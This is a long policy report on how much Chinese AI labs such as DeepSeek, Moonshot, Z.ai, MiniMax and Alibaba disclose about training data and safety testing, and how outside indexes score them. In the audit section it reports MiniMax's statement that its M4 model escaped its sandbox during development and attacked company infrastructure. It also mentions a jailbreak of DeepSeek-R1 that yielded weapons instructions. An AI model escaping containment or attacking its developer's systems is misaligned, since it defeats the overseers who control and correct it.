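# Transparency of Chinese frontier AI labs: what public disclosure can and cannot establish

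## The labs, what they publish, and grades of evidence

An AI company is transparent to the extent that outsiders can learn how it built a model, what the model can do and what harm it might cause. Most of China's leading developers have published the trained parameters of their language models for anyone to download, along with long technical reports, but they say little about their training data and release few safety test results.

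Users well beyond China depend on what these companies disclose. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), found that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, between August 2024 and August 2025, compared with 15.8% for US developers. More than a dozen Chinese organisations release powerful models there. The best known are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and MiniMax.

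### The developers and their flagship models

In early December 2026 outsiders could download the newest leading model of only two of these five companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company founded in 2023 under the investment firm High-Flyer, became famous in January 2025 with its R1 model. On September 10, it released V4.1-Flash and announced that it was phasing out the larger V4-Pro (DeepSeek, 2026). The weights of V4.1-Flash (its trained parameters) are on Hugging Face under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. A successor, V4.1-Pro, is due, but the latest entry in DeepSeek's release list for programmers is a minor update of V4.1-Flash on October 17.

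Moonshot AI, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models. It published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, twelve days after making the model available to customers on its own servers, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The model has about 2.8 trillion parameters, about 104 billion of which are active for each token (a word fragment). This design, called a mixture of experts, is common among Chinese labs because it saves computing power. Moonshot's custom licence requires any company that sells access to the model and earns more than $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement. It also requires very large products to display the Kimi name.

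News Anyway's *Z.ai Ox Alpha Model's Secret Run Breaks OpenRouter Records* (2026) reports that Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, started in 2019 with technology from Tsinghua University and listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. As a listed company, it must publish annual results, which put its 2025 research and development spending at RMB 3.18 billion. Z.ai launched its flagship model, GLM-5.4, in November for paying subscribers only. It has promised to release the weights once it finishes strengthening the model's safeguards, but Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* notes that it gave no date. Z.ai did release the weights of the previous flagship, GLM-5.3, but it dropped the MIT licence and now requires a security review from providers with revenue above $10 billion.

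MiniMax, a Shanghai company that also listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, unveiled the 2.74-trillion-parameter M4 on December 3 and published a technical report, but has not yet released the weights. Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026) reports that the company hopes to release them within a few weeks, after internal and third-party safety reviews. Its newest open-weight model is the smaller M3.1 Flash, which dates from October 23 according to TechNode's *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model* (2026).

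Alibaba, the e-commerce group behind the widely downloaded Qwen family, has moved furthest away from open weights. It launched Qwen4-Max on November 16 without releasing the weights. Stan (2026) noted at the time, in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, that this was a break with earlier Qwen flagships. Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model* reports that Alibaba intends to open only the smaller Qwen4 models.

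China's other large technology companies vary as much. TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026) reports that Tencent released the weights of its flagship Hy4 on November 20. Baidu gave up its closed strategy in June 2025, and ByteDance has kept at least its video model Seedance 2.5 closed, according to The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model to top an AI*.

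### How developers make a model, and where they could disclose it

To build a model, developers first gather web pages, code, scientific papers and often images or video, then filter out what they consider useless or harmful. A full data statement would list the sources, their licences and the filtering rules. DeepSeek discussed its data in the technical report for V4, the model family it previewed in April 2026. According to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*, DeepSeek gave the size of the corpus (33 trillion tokens for V4-Pro) and described some of the filtering, but named no datasets or licence sources.

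In pre-training, software runs this corpus through the model and gradually adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. Developers usually describe the architecture and the quantity of data in the technical report. Open weights also come with a configuration file, which lists details such as the number of layers. This file is less likely to contain errors than the report, because the model will not load properly if the file and the weights do not match. Outsiders could learn far more from training code, logs and snapshots of the model taken during the run, but developers seldom publish them.

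Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour with examples and rewards. For V4, DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models for mathematics, code and other tasks, then trained a single model on their outputs, a technique called distillation. When labs publish such a recipe, it is again usually in the technical report. The examples and the rules for giving rewards would show more exactly what the developer wanted the model to do and to refuse.

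Developers put capability evaluation scores in the technical report or in the model card, a short document on the model's properties and limits. Safety results belong in a system card, a longer document common at US labs. Tencent (2026) promised system cards for Hy4 when it launched the model. Test scripts and the model's full answers would let an outsider see how the developer arrived at a score, which a table of results does not show.

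At release, the developer decides whether outsiders get the weight files, a licence, or only an API, the interface through which other software calls a model on the company's servers. API users depend on the change log, the running list of updates, to know which model they are using. For example, when DeepSeek phased out V4-Pro, it answered every API request for that model with V4.1-Flash from September 14. A researcher who missed the notice would have tested V4.1-Flash under the name V4-Pro, while anyone who had downloaded V4-Pro still had the original.

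### Open weights and open source

News reports often call all of these models "open source", and DeepSeek uses the term for its own work. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, uses a stricter definition. Its Open Source AI Definition, from October 2024, requires the parameters, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers do not have to release the data itself, but they must describe all of it, including any part they cannot share, and say where others can obtain whatever is public or for sale.

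Meinhardt and colleagues note that many have argued for going further and sharing the training data as well as the code, but that this degree of openness is uncommon anywhere.

A typical DeepSeek release falls well short of both standards. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash page on Hugging Face has the weight files, a model card, the MIT licence, a technical report and instructions for running the model with common software. DeepSeek's releases do not usually include the training data or the full training code. A user can therefore run, alter and test the model without DeepSeek's permission, but cannot rebuild it or look up what it was trained on.

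The licence can also be an obstacle. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro are free to download, but Moonshot places a condition on companies that sell access to the model. That condition does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, which requires that anyone may use a system for any purpose without asking permission.

### Five grades of evidence

This report grades published claims about a model by how far people outside the company have been able to check them. Five grades cover most cases. Each claim is graded separately because a single release page may contain claims with different grades.

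The weakest grade of evidence is the **stated claim**, something the developer says that nobody outside has checked. DeepSeek justified retiring V4-Pro by saying that tests "by multiple parties" had put V4.1-Flash ahead. PyTorchKR's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a review on the Korean PyTorch forum, compared the announcement with the model card and the 51-page technical report. The claim appears only in the announcement and the API documentation, and DeepSeek published no supporting data.

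A **consistency check** tests whether published figures agree with one another and with known facts. For example, anyone can check the stated parameter count of Kimi K3.1 Pro against the size of its files on Hugging Face. In a common format each parameter takes up two bytes, so 2.8 trillion parameters should fill about 5.6 terabytes, as ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* calculates. Compressed to half a byte each, they should fill about 1.4 terabytes. A large mismatch would show that the stated count is false, while a match would confirm the size but provide no information about the training.

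Two labs can also publish the same figure without independently confirming it. DeepSeek reported a top score of 42.6 for its October update on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model*. Moonshot listed the same score for that model in its own comparison table. Moonshot may have rerun the test, but it may equally have copied the number.

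**Reproduction** means that outsiders follow a published method and get a similar result. To test DeepSeek's V4 recipe, a university group could train several small specialist models, distil them into one and see whether the combined model keeps the specialists' skills. Success would support the claim that the method works, but it would not show whether DeepSeek used exactly that method or what data it used.

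With **independent measurement**, outsiders test the model itself. ABC Color's *La china MiniMax lanza una IA más rápida y barata* (2026) reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis gave MiniMax's M3.1 Flash 42 points on its index, against 29 for its predecessor. The article also reports that the model cuts the cost of certain tasks by 70%, but identifies this figure as MiniMax's own estimate. Meinhardt and colleagues cite a finding by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, that many leading models perform differently in independent tests than in their developers' own.

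The strongest grade is an **audit with access**, in which outsiders inspect data, logs, staff or internal models that are not public. No completed audit appears to be on the public record for any of the five labs. The third-party review that MiniMax has promised for M4 might become one, depending on what the reviewers get to see. MiniMax says that during development M4 broke out of its sandbox, a sealed test environment, and attacked the company's infrastructure. The company says it then reduced some of the public version's cyber capabilities. Testing only the public version would count as an independent measurement. To audit MiniMax's account, reviewers would need the earlier version and the incident logs.

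Detail in a disclosure is useful as evidence when it gives outsiders something that could prove the developer wrong, as a parameter count does once the weights are public. DeepSeek's figure of 33 trillion training tokens may well be accurate, but nobody can determine that number from the weights. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro and reports that the finished model solves 81% of the problems on xdev-bench-hard, against 90.5% for an unrestricted version. Outsiders can check neither figure, because the test is internal to Moonshot and the unrestricted version is not public.

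### Who relies on these disclosures

Companies that deploy the models have the most immediate interest in what the labs disclose. The financial company Revolut had 2,000 engineers programming with GLM-5.3 on its own servers, according to Xataka. Such a company needs to know what the licence allows, whether the model performs as advertised on the company's tasks, and whether the next version will be downloadable. It also has to consider whether the weights could contain hidden behaviour that ordinary testing would miss. It can read the licence and test the model's performance, but it has to rely on the developer's word about whether future weights will be released.

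Regulators need evidence of what data went into a particular version of a model, which safety tests the developer ran on it, and who is answerable for the results. Chinese labs need permits from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, to operate their models within the country, and must file information with it. Regulators elsewhere rely mostly on the public documents.

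Security agencies are mainly concerned with what a model could do in hostile hands, including after someone has removed its safeguards. They would want to know this before release, because a developer cannot recall weights that others have downloaded. Developers' statements about removing dangerous capabilities therefore interest them greatly, but these statements are also among the hardest for outsiders to check.

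Researchers need enough detail to repeat a method or a test, and some of them turn the disclosures into transparency scores. Labs have much the same need when they judge one another's models. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, based on a visit to several labs in May 2026, reports that one researcher judged new models through Western evaluators such as Artificial Analysis because Chinese benchmarks were not considered reliable. It also cautions that the hosts were doing their best to make a good impression, so the remark is only a stated claim, although it is unflattering to the Chinese testing industry.

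## How outsiders score disclosure

Three outside groups have scored how much Chinese developers disclose. A Stanford-led team checks companies' documents against a list of 100 questions. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asks a panel of experts to grade companies on safety. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, counted how many Chinese model releases had a published safety result. All three produced low figures for the Chinese labs, but the figures measure different things, and none measures how much testing a lab does in private.

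### Stanford's checklist

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, each worth one point. Each company's score covers one flagship foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which others can build products. Of the indicators, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data, computing power and training methods. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its architecture, capabilities and risks, and how the company releases and updates it. The remaining 36 concern what happens after release: who uses the model, what the company forbids and how it reports incidents.

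Two members of the team separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the other 138 by discussion, so the totals probably depend little on who did the scoring. They depend more on how the information reached the scorers. The team asked 23 companies to report on their own practices, and only seven did, six American companies and Israel's AI21 Labs. The team itself compiled the reports for the other six companies it scored, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, according to the list of reports from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Stanford CRFM, 2025). Baidu declined the invitation and Z.ai, invited under its old name Zhipu, did not respond, so neither has a score. Moonshot and MiniMax have no score either.

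A company that fills in its own report can disclose new facts there and earn points for them. Companies could also respond to their initial scores, and the average rose by almost ten points between the initial and final versions. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that a company's effort considerably influences its score. DeepSeek and Alibaba may therefore have missed points they could have earned by engaging with the researchers. But their silence can't fully explain their scores, because the team also compiled Anthropic's report, and Anthropic still scored well above both.

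The team may also have overlooked some Chinese disclosures. It searched company websites, code repositories, papers and regulatory filings, and a Chinese-speaking author handled documents that were not in English. An AI agent separately searched the same kinds of sources. For Alibaba, the agent found additional information on 16 indicators, and the human searchers found information that the agent had missed on another 16. Because each search missed so much that the other found, there was probably more that neither found, although finding it would not always have changed the score.

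Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave DeepSeek 32 points and Alibaba 26, compared with an average of about 41. IBM scored 95, the index's highest total so far, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. The average was 58 in 2024, but the two averages are not directly comparable because the team has since replaced or tightened most of its questions. Only nine indicators are unchanged, and 55 are new. Some companies did disclose less than before. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba were scored for the first time in 2025, so they have no earlier scores to compare.

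The breakdown by topic is more informative than the totals. DeepSeek scored 75% on basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. It came third on computing power, with 44%, because it had disclosed the length of the final training run, the hardware, the provider and how it divides computing power among its teams. It scored only 17% on how it acquired its data, and 20% each on risks and on mitigations, the measures a developer takes to reduce those risks. It scored zero on usage data, the model's impact, monitoring after release and safeguards in products built on the model.

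Alibaba matched DeepSeek on model information and data but scored only 11% on computing power. It had no points for risks or mitigations.

These scores describe DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3, the companies' flagships in May 2025. Both companies have released several models since then. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max is closed, so it would lose the point for open weights that Qwen 3 earned. It could also lose several points for model information if Alibaba withholds its parameter count and architecture, as it did for Qwen3.7-Max, an earlier closed model.

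A developer can also earn a point in the index for a claim that the scorers cannot verify. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* lists the evidence behind each of DeepSeek's scores. DeepSeek says it screens its training data for hate speech, pornography, violence and spam. The Stanford team gave it one point for naming its methods and another for explaining their purpose, but withheld the point for describing how it carries them out. The team could not inspect the data to check whether the filters work or whether DeepSeek uses them. The two points show that DeepSeek made what the previous section calls a stated claim, and that the claim was specific enough to satisfy the definition. A developer can even satisfy the indicator on the working conditions of the people who produce its data by saying that it does not know what those conditions are.

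Open weights are an exception, because anyone can confirm their release by downloading the files. But the index counts every indicator equally, so releasing the weights earns one point, the same as publishing the terms of use.

### Grades from an expert panel

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers more than disclosure. It has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. A safety framework is a company's written plan for identifying dangerous capabilities and deciding what to do about them. Existential safety refers to plans for keeping control of AI systems far more capable than today's.

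The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to June 3, 2026 and sent the companies a survey on subjects that public documents often leave out, such as whistleblowing policies and external testing before release. Seven researchers and governance experts then graded each company in each domain, and each could decide how much weight to give the indicators. The institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0, and kept the individual grades confidential.

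| Company | Score | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Current harms | Information sharing | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | B- | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D | No |
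| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | D- | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | D- | No |

The 0.01 difference between Z.ai and Alibaba is meaningless, since one reviewer grading slightly more harshly could reverse it. Because the individual grades are confidential, readers cannot tell whether the reviewers largely agreed about DeepSeek, which scored 0.47, or gave it widely different grades. The gap between the Chinese companies and the top three is far too wide for these doubts to matter.

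Z.ai and Alibaba earned their best grade, a C-, for current harms, where they did better than Meta. That domain includes results from four sets of safety benchmarks (two from Stanford), which test how a model behaves. A lab can do well on them without publishing a safety report. In risk assessment, by contrast, the panel looked for evidence of tests for dangerous capabilities, trials with human participants and outside reviews. A lab that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing would look much the same to the panel as one that does not test.

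Companies had a chance to correct that impression in the survey, which had six questions on external testing before release and nine on safety practices, frameworks and teams. Of the three Chinese companies, only Z.ai replied, and the institute describes it as more transparent than its Chinese peers. Z.ai still received an F for risk assessment, a grade that is harder to attribute to silence alone because the company did reply. For Alibaba and DeepSeek, the panel had only the public record.

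The institute gives Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek the same written recommendations in the same words: publish a safety framework and a governance structure, do more than follow regulation, and set up a whistleblower policy. The three companies may well have identical gaps, but the repeated wording also suggests that the evaluators had few facts about how the companies differ.

Several indicators score a company's political choices, including whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, its positions on safety regulation and its policies on military use. The grades for information sharing are more useful to a reader who only wants to know what a lab has disclosed about its models, though that domain also includes the superintelligence statement.

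### Counting published safety results

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis took a narrower measurement, counting the Chinese models for which the public can find a safety test result. It reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and September 15, 2026 by nine companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. The Indian Express reported that SemiAnalysis found a result for 31 of the models, or 3.6%, and that only nine of those had a result available at or before launch. Of the three measurements, only this one includes Moonshot and MiniMax.

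Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) gives the most detail on the method. SemiAnalysis listed 741 models intended for products and 116 research models, and recorded each model's release date and licence, and whether its weights were available. Its analysts then searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports. A document counted only if it contained a figure or a substantive conclusion on a subject such as harmful output, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities or resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. A general statement that the developer had trained or tested the model for safety did not count.

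This is a stricter standard than Stanford's. DeepSeek says in a public document on its models and training that it conducts safety evaluations and simulated attacks. SemiAnalysis would not count that statement because it gives no result for a named model. Stanford's team sometimes gives points for general descriptions, as the data-filtering example shows.

SemiAnalysis found a safety result for 31 of the 857 models and no safety disclosure for 813. The press coverage does not explain the other 13, whose documents may have discussed safety in terms too vague to qualify. Counting all 13 would have raised the share with a result only to 5.1%, which hardly affects the conclusion.

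The way SemiAnalysis counts models has a much larger effect. Chinese labs often release a model in many sizes and variants, and SemiAnalysis did not apply a flagship's result to the other versions. If a developer tested only the largest model in a family of twelve and published the result, SemiAnalysis would record one disclosure out of twelve, or 8%, while a count by family would record 100%. As an illustration, if the 857 models belonged to families of five on average, and each of the 31 results came from a different family, about 18% of families would have a result. The share would be lower if several results came from the same family.

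The strict rule still makes sense, because a small model does not necessarily refuse the same requests as a large one, and a variant with extra training may behave differently from the original. A company that deploys a small Qwen model learns little about it from a test of the flagship. The 3.6% is a reasonable estimate of how often someone who picks a Chinese model at random will find a safety result for it, but it is a poor guide to how many of the important launches came with one.

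The period covered also lowers the percentage, because a research model from 2021 counts as much as a 2026 flagship that can write and run its own code. Leaving out the 116 research models would raise the share to only 4.2%, even if all 31 results belonged to product models. A count limited to flagships from the past two years would be more useful to anyone deciding whether to trust a current model.

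SemiAnalysis warns against ranking the nine companies by their percentages, because the companies name and number their models differently. A lab that releases each model size separately may have a larger denominator than one that announces the whole family at once.

SemiAnalysis also reported that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model (one of the most capable of its time) with public dangerous-capability tests covering cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control. This claim does not depend on the denominator, and a single counterexample would refute it, which makes it stronger than any percentage. Moonshot has since published its cyber result for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but that covers only one of the three risks.

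For 22 of the 31 models, the result appeared after launch. A late result can still lead to better safeguards if the model runs only on the developer's servers, but people may have downloaded an open-weight model long before they learn how it performed.

A lab that publishes no test results may still have run the tests. Baptista says in the opening summary of *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats*, the French version of a Reuters report on the count, that SemiAnalysis measured publication and did not investigate internal testing. When DeepSeek released V3.2 with documents that mentioned no safety tests, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* allowed that the company might have run some and kept the results to itself. Neither case gives a user grounds for confidence in the model, but a lab with unpublished results could release them immediately, while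 a lab that has never run the tests first has to build a team that can.

### Duties to the Chinese authorities

A Chinese lab could fairly object that these scorecards reward the habits of Western companies. The Future of Life Institute gives credit for reporting under the G7's Hiroshima Process, although China is not a G7 member, and for signing the European Union's code of practice. Stanford's list has indicators for bug bounties, whistleblower protection and legal protection for outside researchers, which are more familiar to American companies than to Chinese ones. Chinese labs also answer to regulators whose files the scorers never see. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* quotes a scientist who told the journal Nature that DeepSeek was "the most regulated" AI company in the world.

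SemiAnalysis searched the developers' own cards, notes and reports, so it could have missed results published only by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute that runs its own safety assessments. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) reports that CAICT invited Chinese companies to register their models for tests in June and July, and would then issue certificates and publicise the results. A certificate without findings would not have met SemiAnalysis's definition.

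Incident reports are another example. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, explains in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that rules from 2025 require Chinese companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. Colville also describes a case in which the state channel seems to have replaced a public one. Z.ai published a list of software vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found, then took it down and announced that future findings would go through state vulnerability databases. A scorer who marks Z.ai down for the missing list would be right that the public knows less, but could be wrong to blame the company.

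Even so, the scorers have taken some account of Chinese regulation. The Future of Life Institute writes that the ratings of all three Chinese companies largely reflect the regulatory environment, so its panel appears to have given them some credit for the rules they must follow. It criticizes them for doing little beyond following those rules. Stanford's checklist includes one indicator for coordinating with government bodies after release and another for commitments to governments. A Chinese lab could try to earn either point by publicly describing its dealings with the regulator. Alibaba and DeepSeek both scored zero on monitoring after release, the topic that includes government coordination.

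The regulators' files probably don't contain the results that outsiders miss most, either. According to SemiAnalysis, China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and don't require developers to assess or publish the risks of a model's capabilities. Close supervision also doesn't guarantee a safe model. Testers at the China Media Project, which publishes Lingua Sinica, easily got DeepSeek-R1 to give instructions for making weapons.

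The objection is therefore a reason not to read these scores as a verdict on how responsible a lab is. It does not refute the narrower claim that the public can find out little about safety at these companies, since a hospital in Brazil or a bank in London cannot consult even the most thorough file in Beijing.

### DeepSeek and Alibaba beside US and European developers

Of the three measurements, only Stanford's breaks down by topic what Chinese and Western companies disclose about their models. The table shows the share of indicators that Wan and colleagues awarded on seven topics for the flagship models of May 2025.

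| Topic | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Meta | Mistral | xAI | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model information | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Computing power | 44% | 11% | 22% | 0% | 11% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Data acquisition | 17% | 17% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 33% | 8% | 25% |
| Data properties | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Risks | 20% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% | 60% |
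| Mitigations | 20% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Monitoring after release | 0% | 0% | 29% | 43% | 0% | 43% | 71% | 57% |

Average scores can make companies with very different disclosure practices look alike. Across all 15 topics that Wan and colleagues chart, DeepSeek averages 33% and OpenAI 38%, but what they disclose is nearly opposite. DeepSeek disclosed the size and architecture of its model and a good deal about its hardware, but little about risks. OpenAI disclosed its risk tests and mitigations, but withheld the weights and received no points for information about the model itself.

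Which profile is more useful depends on the reader. An engineer who wants to run and adapt a model needs what DeepSeek provides. A government official who wants to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack will learn more from OpenAI's documents, at least about what the company claims. The official could also have someone test DeepSeek's open weights directly, which isn't possible with OpenAI's closed ones. Such testing takes money and skill, and it can begin only after the model is released.

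The contrast is less clear for other US labs. Google scored no higher than DeepSeek on risks. Of the 13 companies, only Anthropic, OpenAI, IBM and AI21 Labs had evaluated risks before release and reported the results at launch. But by the summer of 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave Google DeepMind the same C+ for risk assessment as Anthropic and OpenAI. Nobody has yet counted US releases by SemiAnalysis's rules. The Indian Express noted that the leading US companies have published safety reports or cards for "some major frontier-model launches". That doesn't establish how their smaller models would fare, and a fair comparison would have to treat those the same way as the smaller Qwen models.

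Meta's scores are the best evidence that DeepSeek's pattern of disclosure is not specifically Chinese. Meta, whose flagship at the time, Llama 4, had open weights, scored 75% for model information, as did DeepSeek and Alibaba. It scored 20% for risks, the same as DeepSeek, and zero for mitigations, the same as Alibaba. The three companies averaged 30 points out of 100. Companies that release weights have little reason to hide the architecture, since the configuration file reveals most of it. They have more reason to withhold risk tests. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability scores help to sell a model, while published risks may expose the company to lawsuits.

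Mistral of France and xAI of the United States did worse than either Chinese company. Stanford scored models that they offered only as a service, and they disclosed almost nothing about how they made them. Mistral earned none of the 34 points for data, computing power and methods. It also came last in the Future of Life Institute's index, behind DeepSeek, although it is based in the region with the most developed AI safety law.

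Companies outside China are also reluctant to answer researchers' questions. The share of companies that agreed to report to Stanford fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, and Anthropic and Mistral were among those that stopped. US companies score higher than others on average. Stanford CRFM attributes the difference to what companies disclose after release, especially about usage, impact and accountability, and notes that US companies also hold the two lowest scores.

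IBM and AI21 Labs both released the weights of the models that Stanford scored, and they averaged 81 points. Their example shows that a developer can release a model's weights and also document it thoroughly, which weakens any claim that disclosing more is impractical for developers of open models. However, neither company has a frontier model on the scale of DeepSeek's, and both sell mainly to businesses, which may require documentation before signing a contract.

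All 13 companies scored zero on disclosing how far their training data overlaps with the benchmarks they use to advertise their models. Only IBM and AI21 Labs published the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat their capability tests. A buyer comparing DeepSeek's benchmark scores with OpenAI's therefore has to trust that neither model had seen the questions before.

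## Training data: what is stated and what can be tested

None of the leading Chinese labs has released the training data of its flagship models, so outsiders cannot check directly whether the data included a benchmark's questions. They can read what the labs say about the data and test a finished model for traces of particular texts.

### DeepSeek's statements

DeepSeek trained V3, the model on which it built R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) devotes only a few paragraphs to this data, mostly about how the company split the text into tokens and packed documents together. DeepSeek writes that it raised the share of mathematics and programming compared with V2 and added languages other than English and Chinese, but it doesn't give the shares for either model.

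The token count is the most specific of these claims, and anyone can check whether it is plausible. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per token for each active parameter. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, so training on 14.8 trillion tokens would take about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek reports that pre-training took 2.664 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800 chips. Each chip would then have performed about 340 trillion operations a second, roughly a third of its rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic. That is believable for a large training run. But the check only compares two of DeepSeek's own figures, and its result would be the same whatever the tokens contained.

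In September 2025, DeepSeek described the training data for V3's base model in the supplement to its Nature paper on R1, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. It says it used only "plain web pages and e-books", with no synthetic data (text written by AI models), but that some of the web pages contained a significant number of answers generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek also says it did not deliberately include OpenAI's output in the cooldown, the last part of pre-training, when developers often use their best data.

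The claim about synthetic data applies only to the pre-training of V3. To turn V3 into R1, DeepSeek used about 800,000 further examples (roughly 4 billion tokens), many of them written by its own models. DeepSeek also seems to use the term "web pages" loosely. It says in the same supplement that it removed GitHub files from the data when they matched test questions, so it presumably counts code files as web pages.

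DeepSeek gives a different description on a public page about how it trains its models. The South China Morning Post reported that the company published the page while Beijing was tightening its oversight of the industry. DeepSeek says there that its pre-training data came mainly from public information online and from unnamed third parties that had authorised the use of their data. Both descriptions could be true if the licensed data was the e-books, or web pages that another company had collected, or if DeepSeek used it only for models other than V3. Otherwise one of them is wrong, but outsiders have no way to find out.

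DeepSeek also says on the page that its researchers produce the question-and-answer pairs for post-training, and that a small portion may draw on what users type into the chatbot, which it anonymises first. Users can opt out. One of the data filters DeepSeek lists there removes text that potentially infringes someone's rights. Such a filter would be hard to build, because a text seldom shows whether its author agreed to the copying.

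### What DeepSeek leaves out

Stanford CRFM asked 20 questions about the data behind R1, and DeepSeek earned the point on five of them. Three were for the size of the data and for the sources and purpose of the synthetic examples in post-training. The other two were the points for naming and explaining its filtering methods. Several of the missing answers would have given outsiders something to check:

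| What DeepSeek did not disclose | What an outsider could do with it |
|---|---|
| The largest public datasets it used | Search them for a particular book, website or test question |
| The name of its web crawler and how sites can opt out | Look for its visits in a site's server logs, or block it |
| The largest licensors and how it pays them | Ask them whether they agreed, and to what |
| The share of each language | Compare it with how well the model handles that language |
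| The share of each kind of source, such as news or code | Judge which publishers have most at stake |
| An independent party with direct access to the data | Ask that party to confirm DeepSeek's other claims |

DeepSeek would lose little by disclosing the name of its web crawler. In the documentation for an early model, the company wrote that it respected robots.txt when it collected data itself. Website owners use this file to list pages that crawlers should not visit. An owner who doesn't know the crawler's name can't single it out in the file or check the server logs to see whether it complied. Someone asked for the name on DeepSeek's GitHub page, and Stanford's researchers found no reply.

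The OSAI Index, a European database that rates the openness of AI models, reached much the same result as the first outside assessment. Its entry states that the R1 paper contains nothing on pre-training or post-training data and that DeepSeek provides no datasheet, a standard form for documenting a dataset. The entry is out of date, since it also says that R1 has no peer-reviewed paper. Updating it with the Nature supplement would add a few sentences about V3's data sources, but no datasheet.

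### What the 2026 reports add

For V4, DeepSeek more than doubled the quantity of data but again named no sources. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company built the new corpus on top of V3's data, particularly emphasized long documents such as scientific papers and technical reports, and collected more text in other languages. During mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training, DeepSeek added agentic data, which records a model carrying out tasks in many steps.

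DeepSeek also filtered out web content generated automatically in batches or from templates, to reduce the risk of model collapse, in which models get worse because they learn from other models' output. Such a filter would probably catch a website with thousands of near-identical product descriptions, but a single well-written chatbot answer on a forum could easily get through. In its account of V4's data, DeepSeek does not repeat its claim that it used no synthetic data, so that claim may not hold for V4.

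Z.ai's *GLM-5* (2026) is more specific. It names Software Heritage, a public archive of source code, as one source of the model's code data, so a tester can at least find files that the model may have trained on. Z.ai also used Wikipedia entries to train software that picks out informative web pages. It collected about 10 million pairs of GitHub issues (reports of a problem) and pull requests (proposed changes to the code), which came to about 160 billion tokens after filtering.

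The same document shows why a claim about synthetic data needs to specify the stage of training. Z.ai writes that its filters strictly avoid AI-generated text in the mathematics and science part of pre-training. In mid-training, however, it used synthetic long documents and synthetic records of agents at work. Quoting only the first statement would give the wrong impression of the model's training data.

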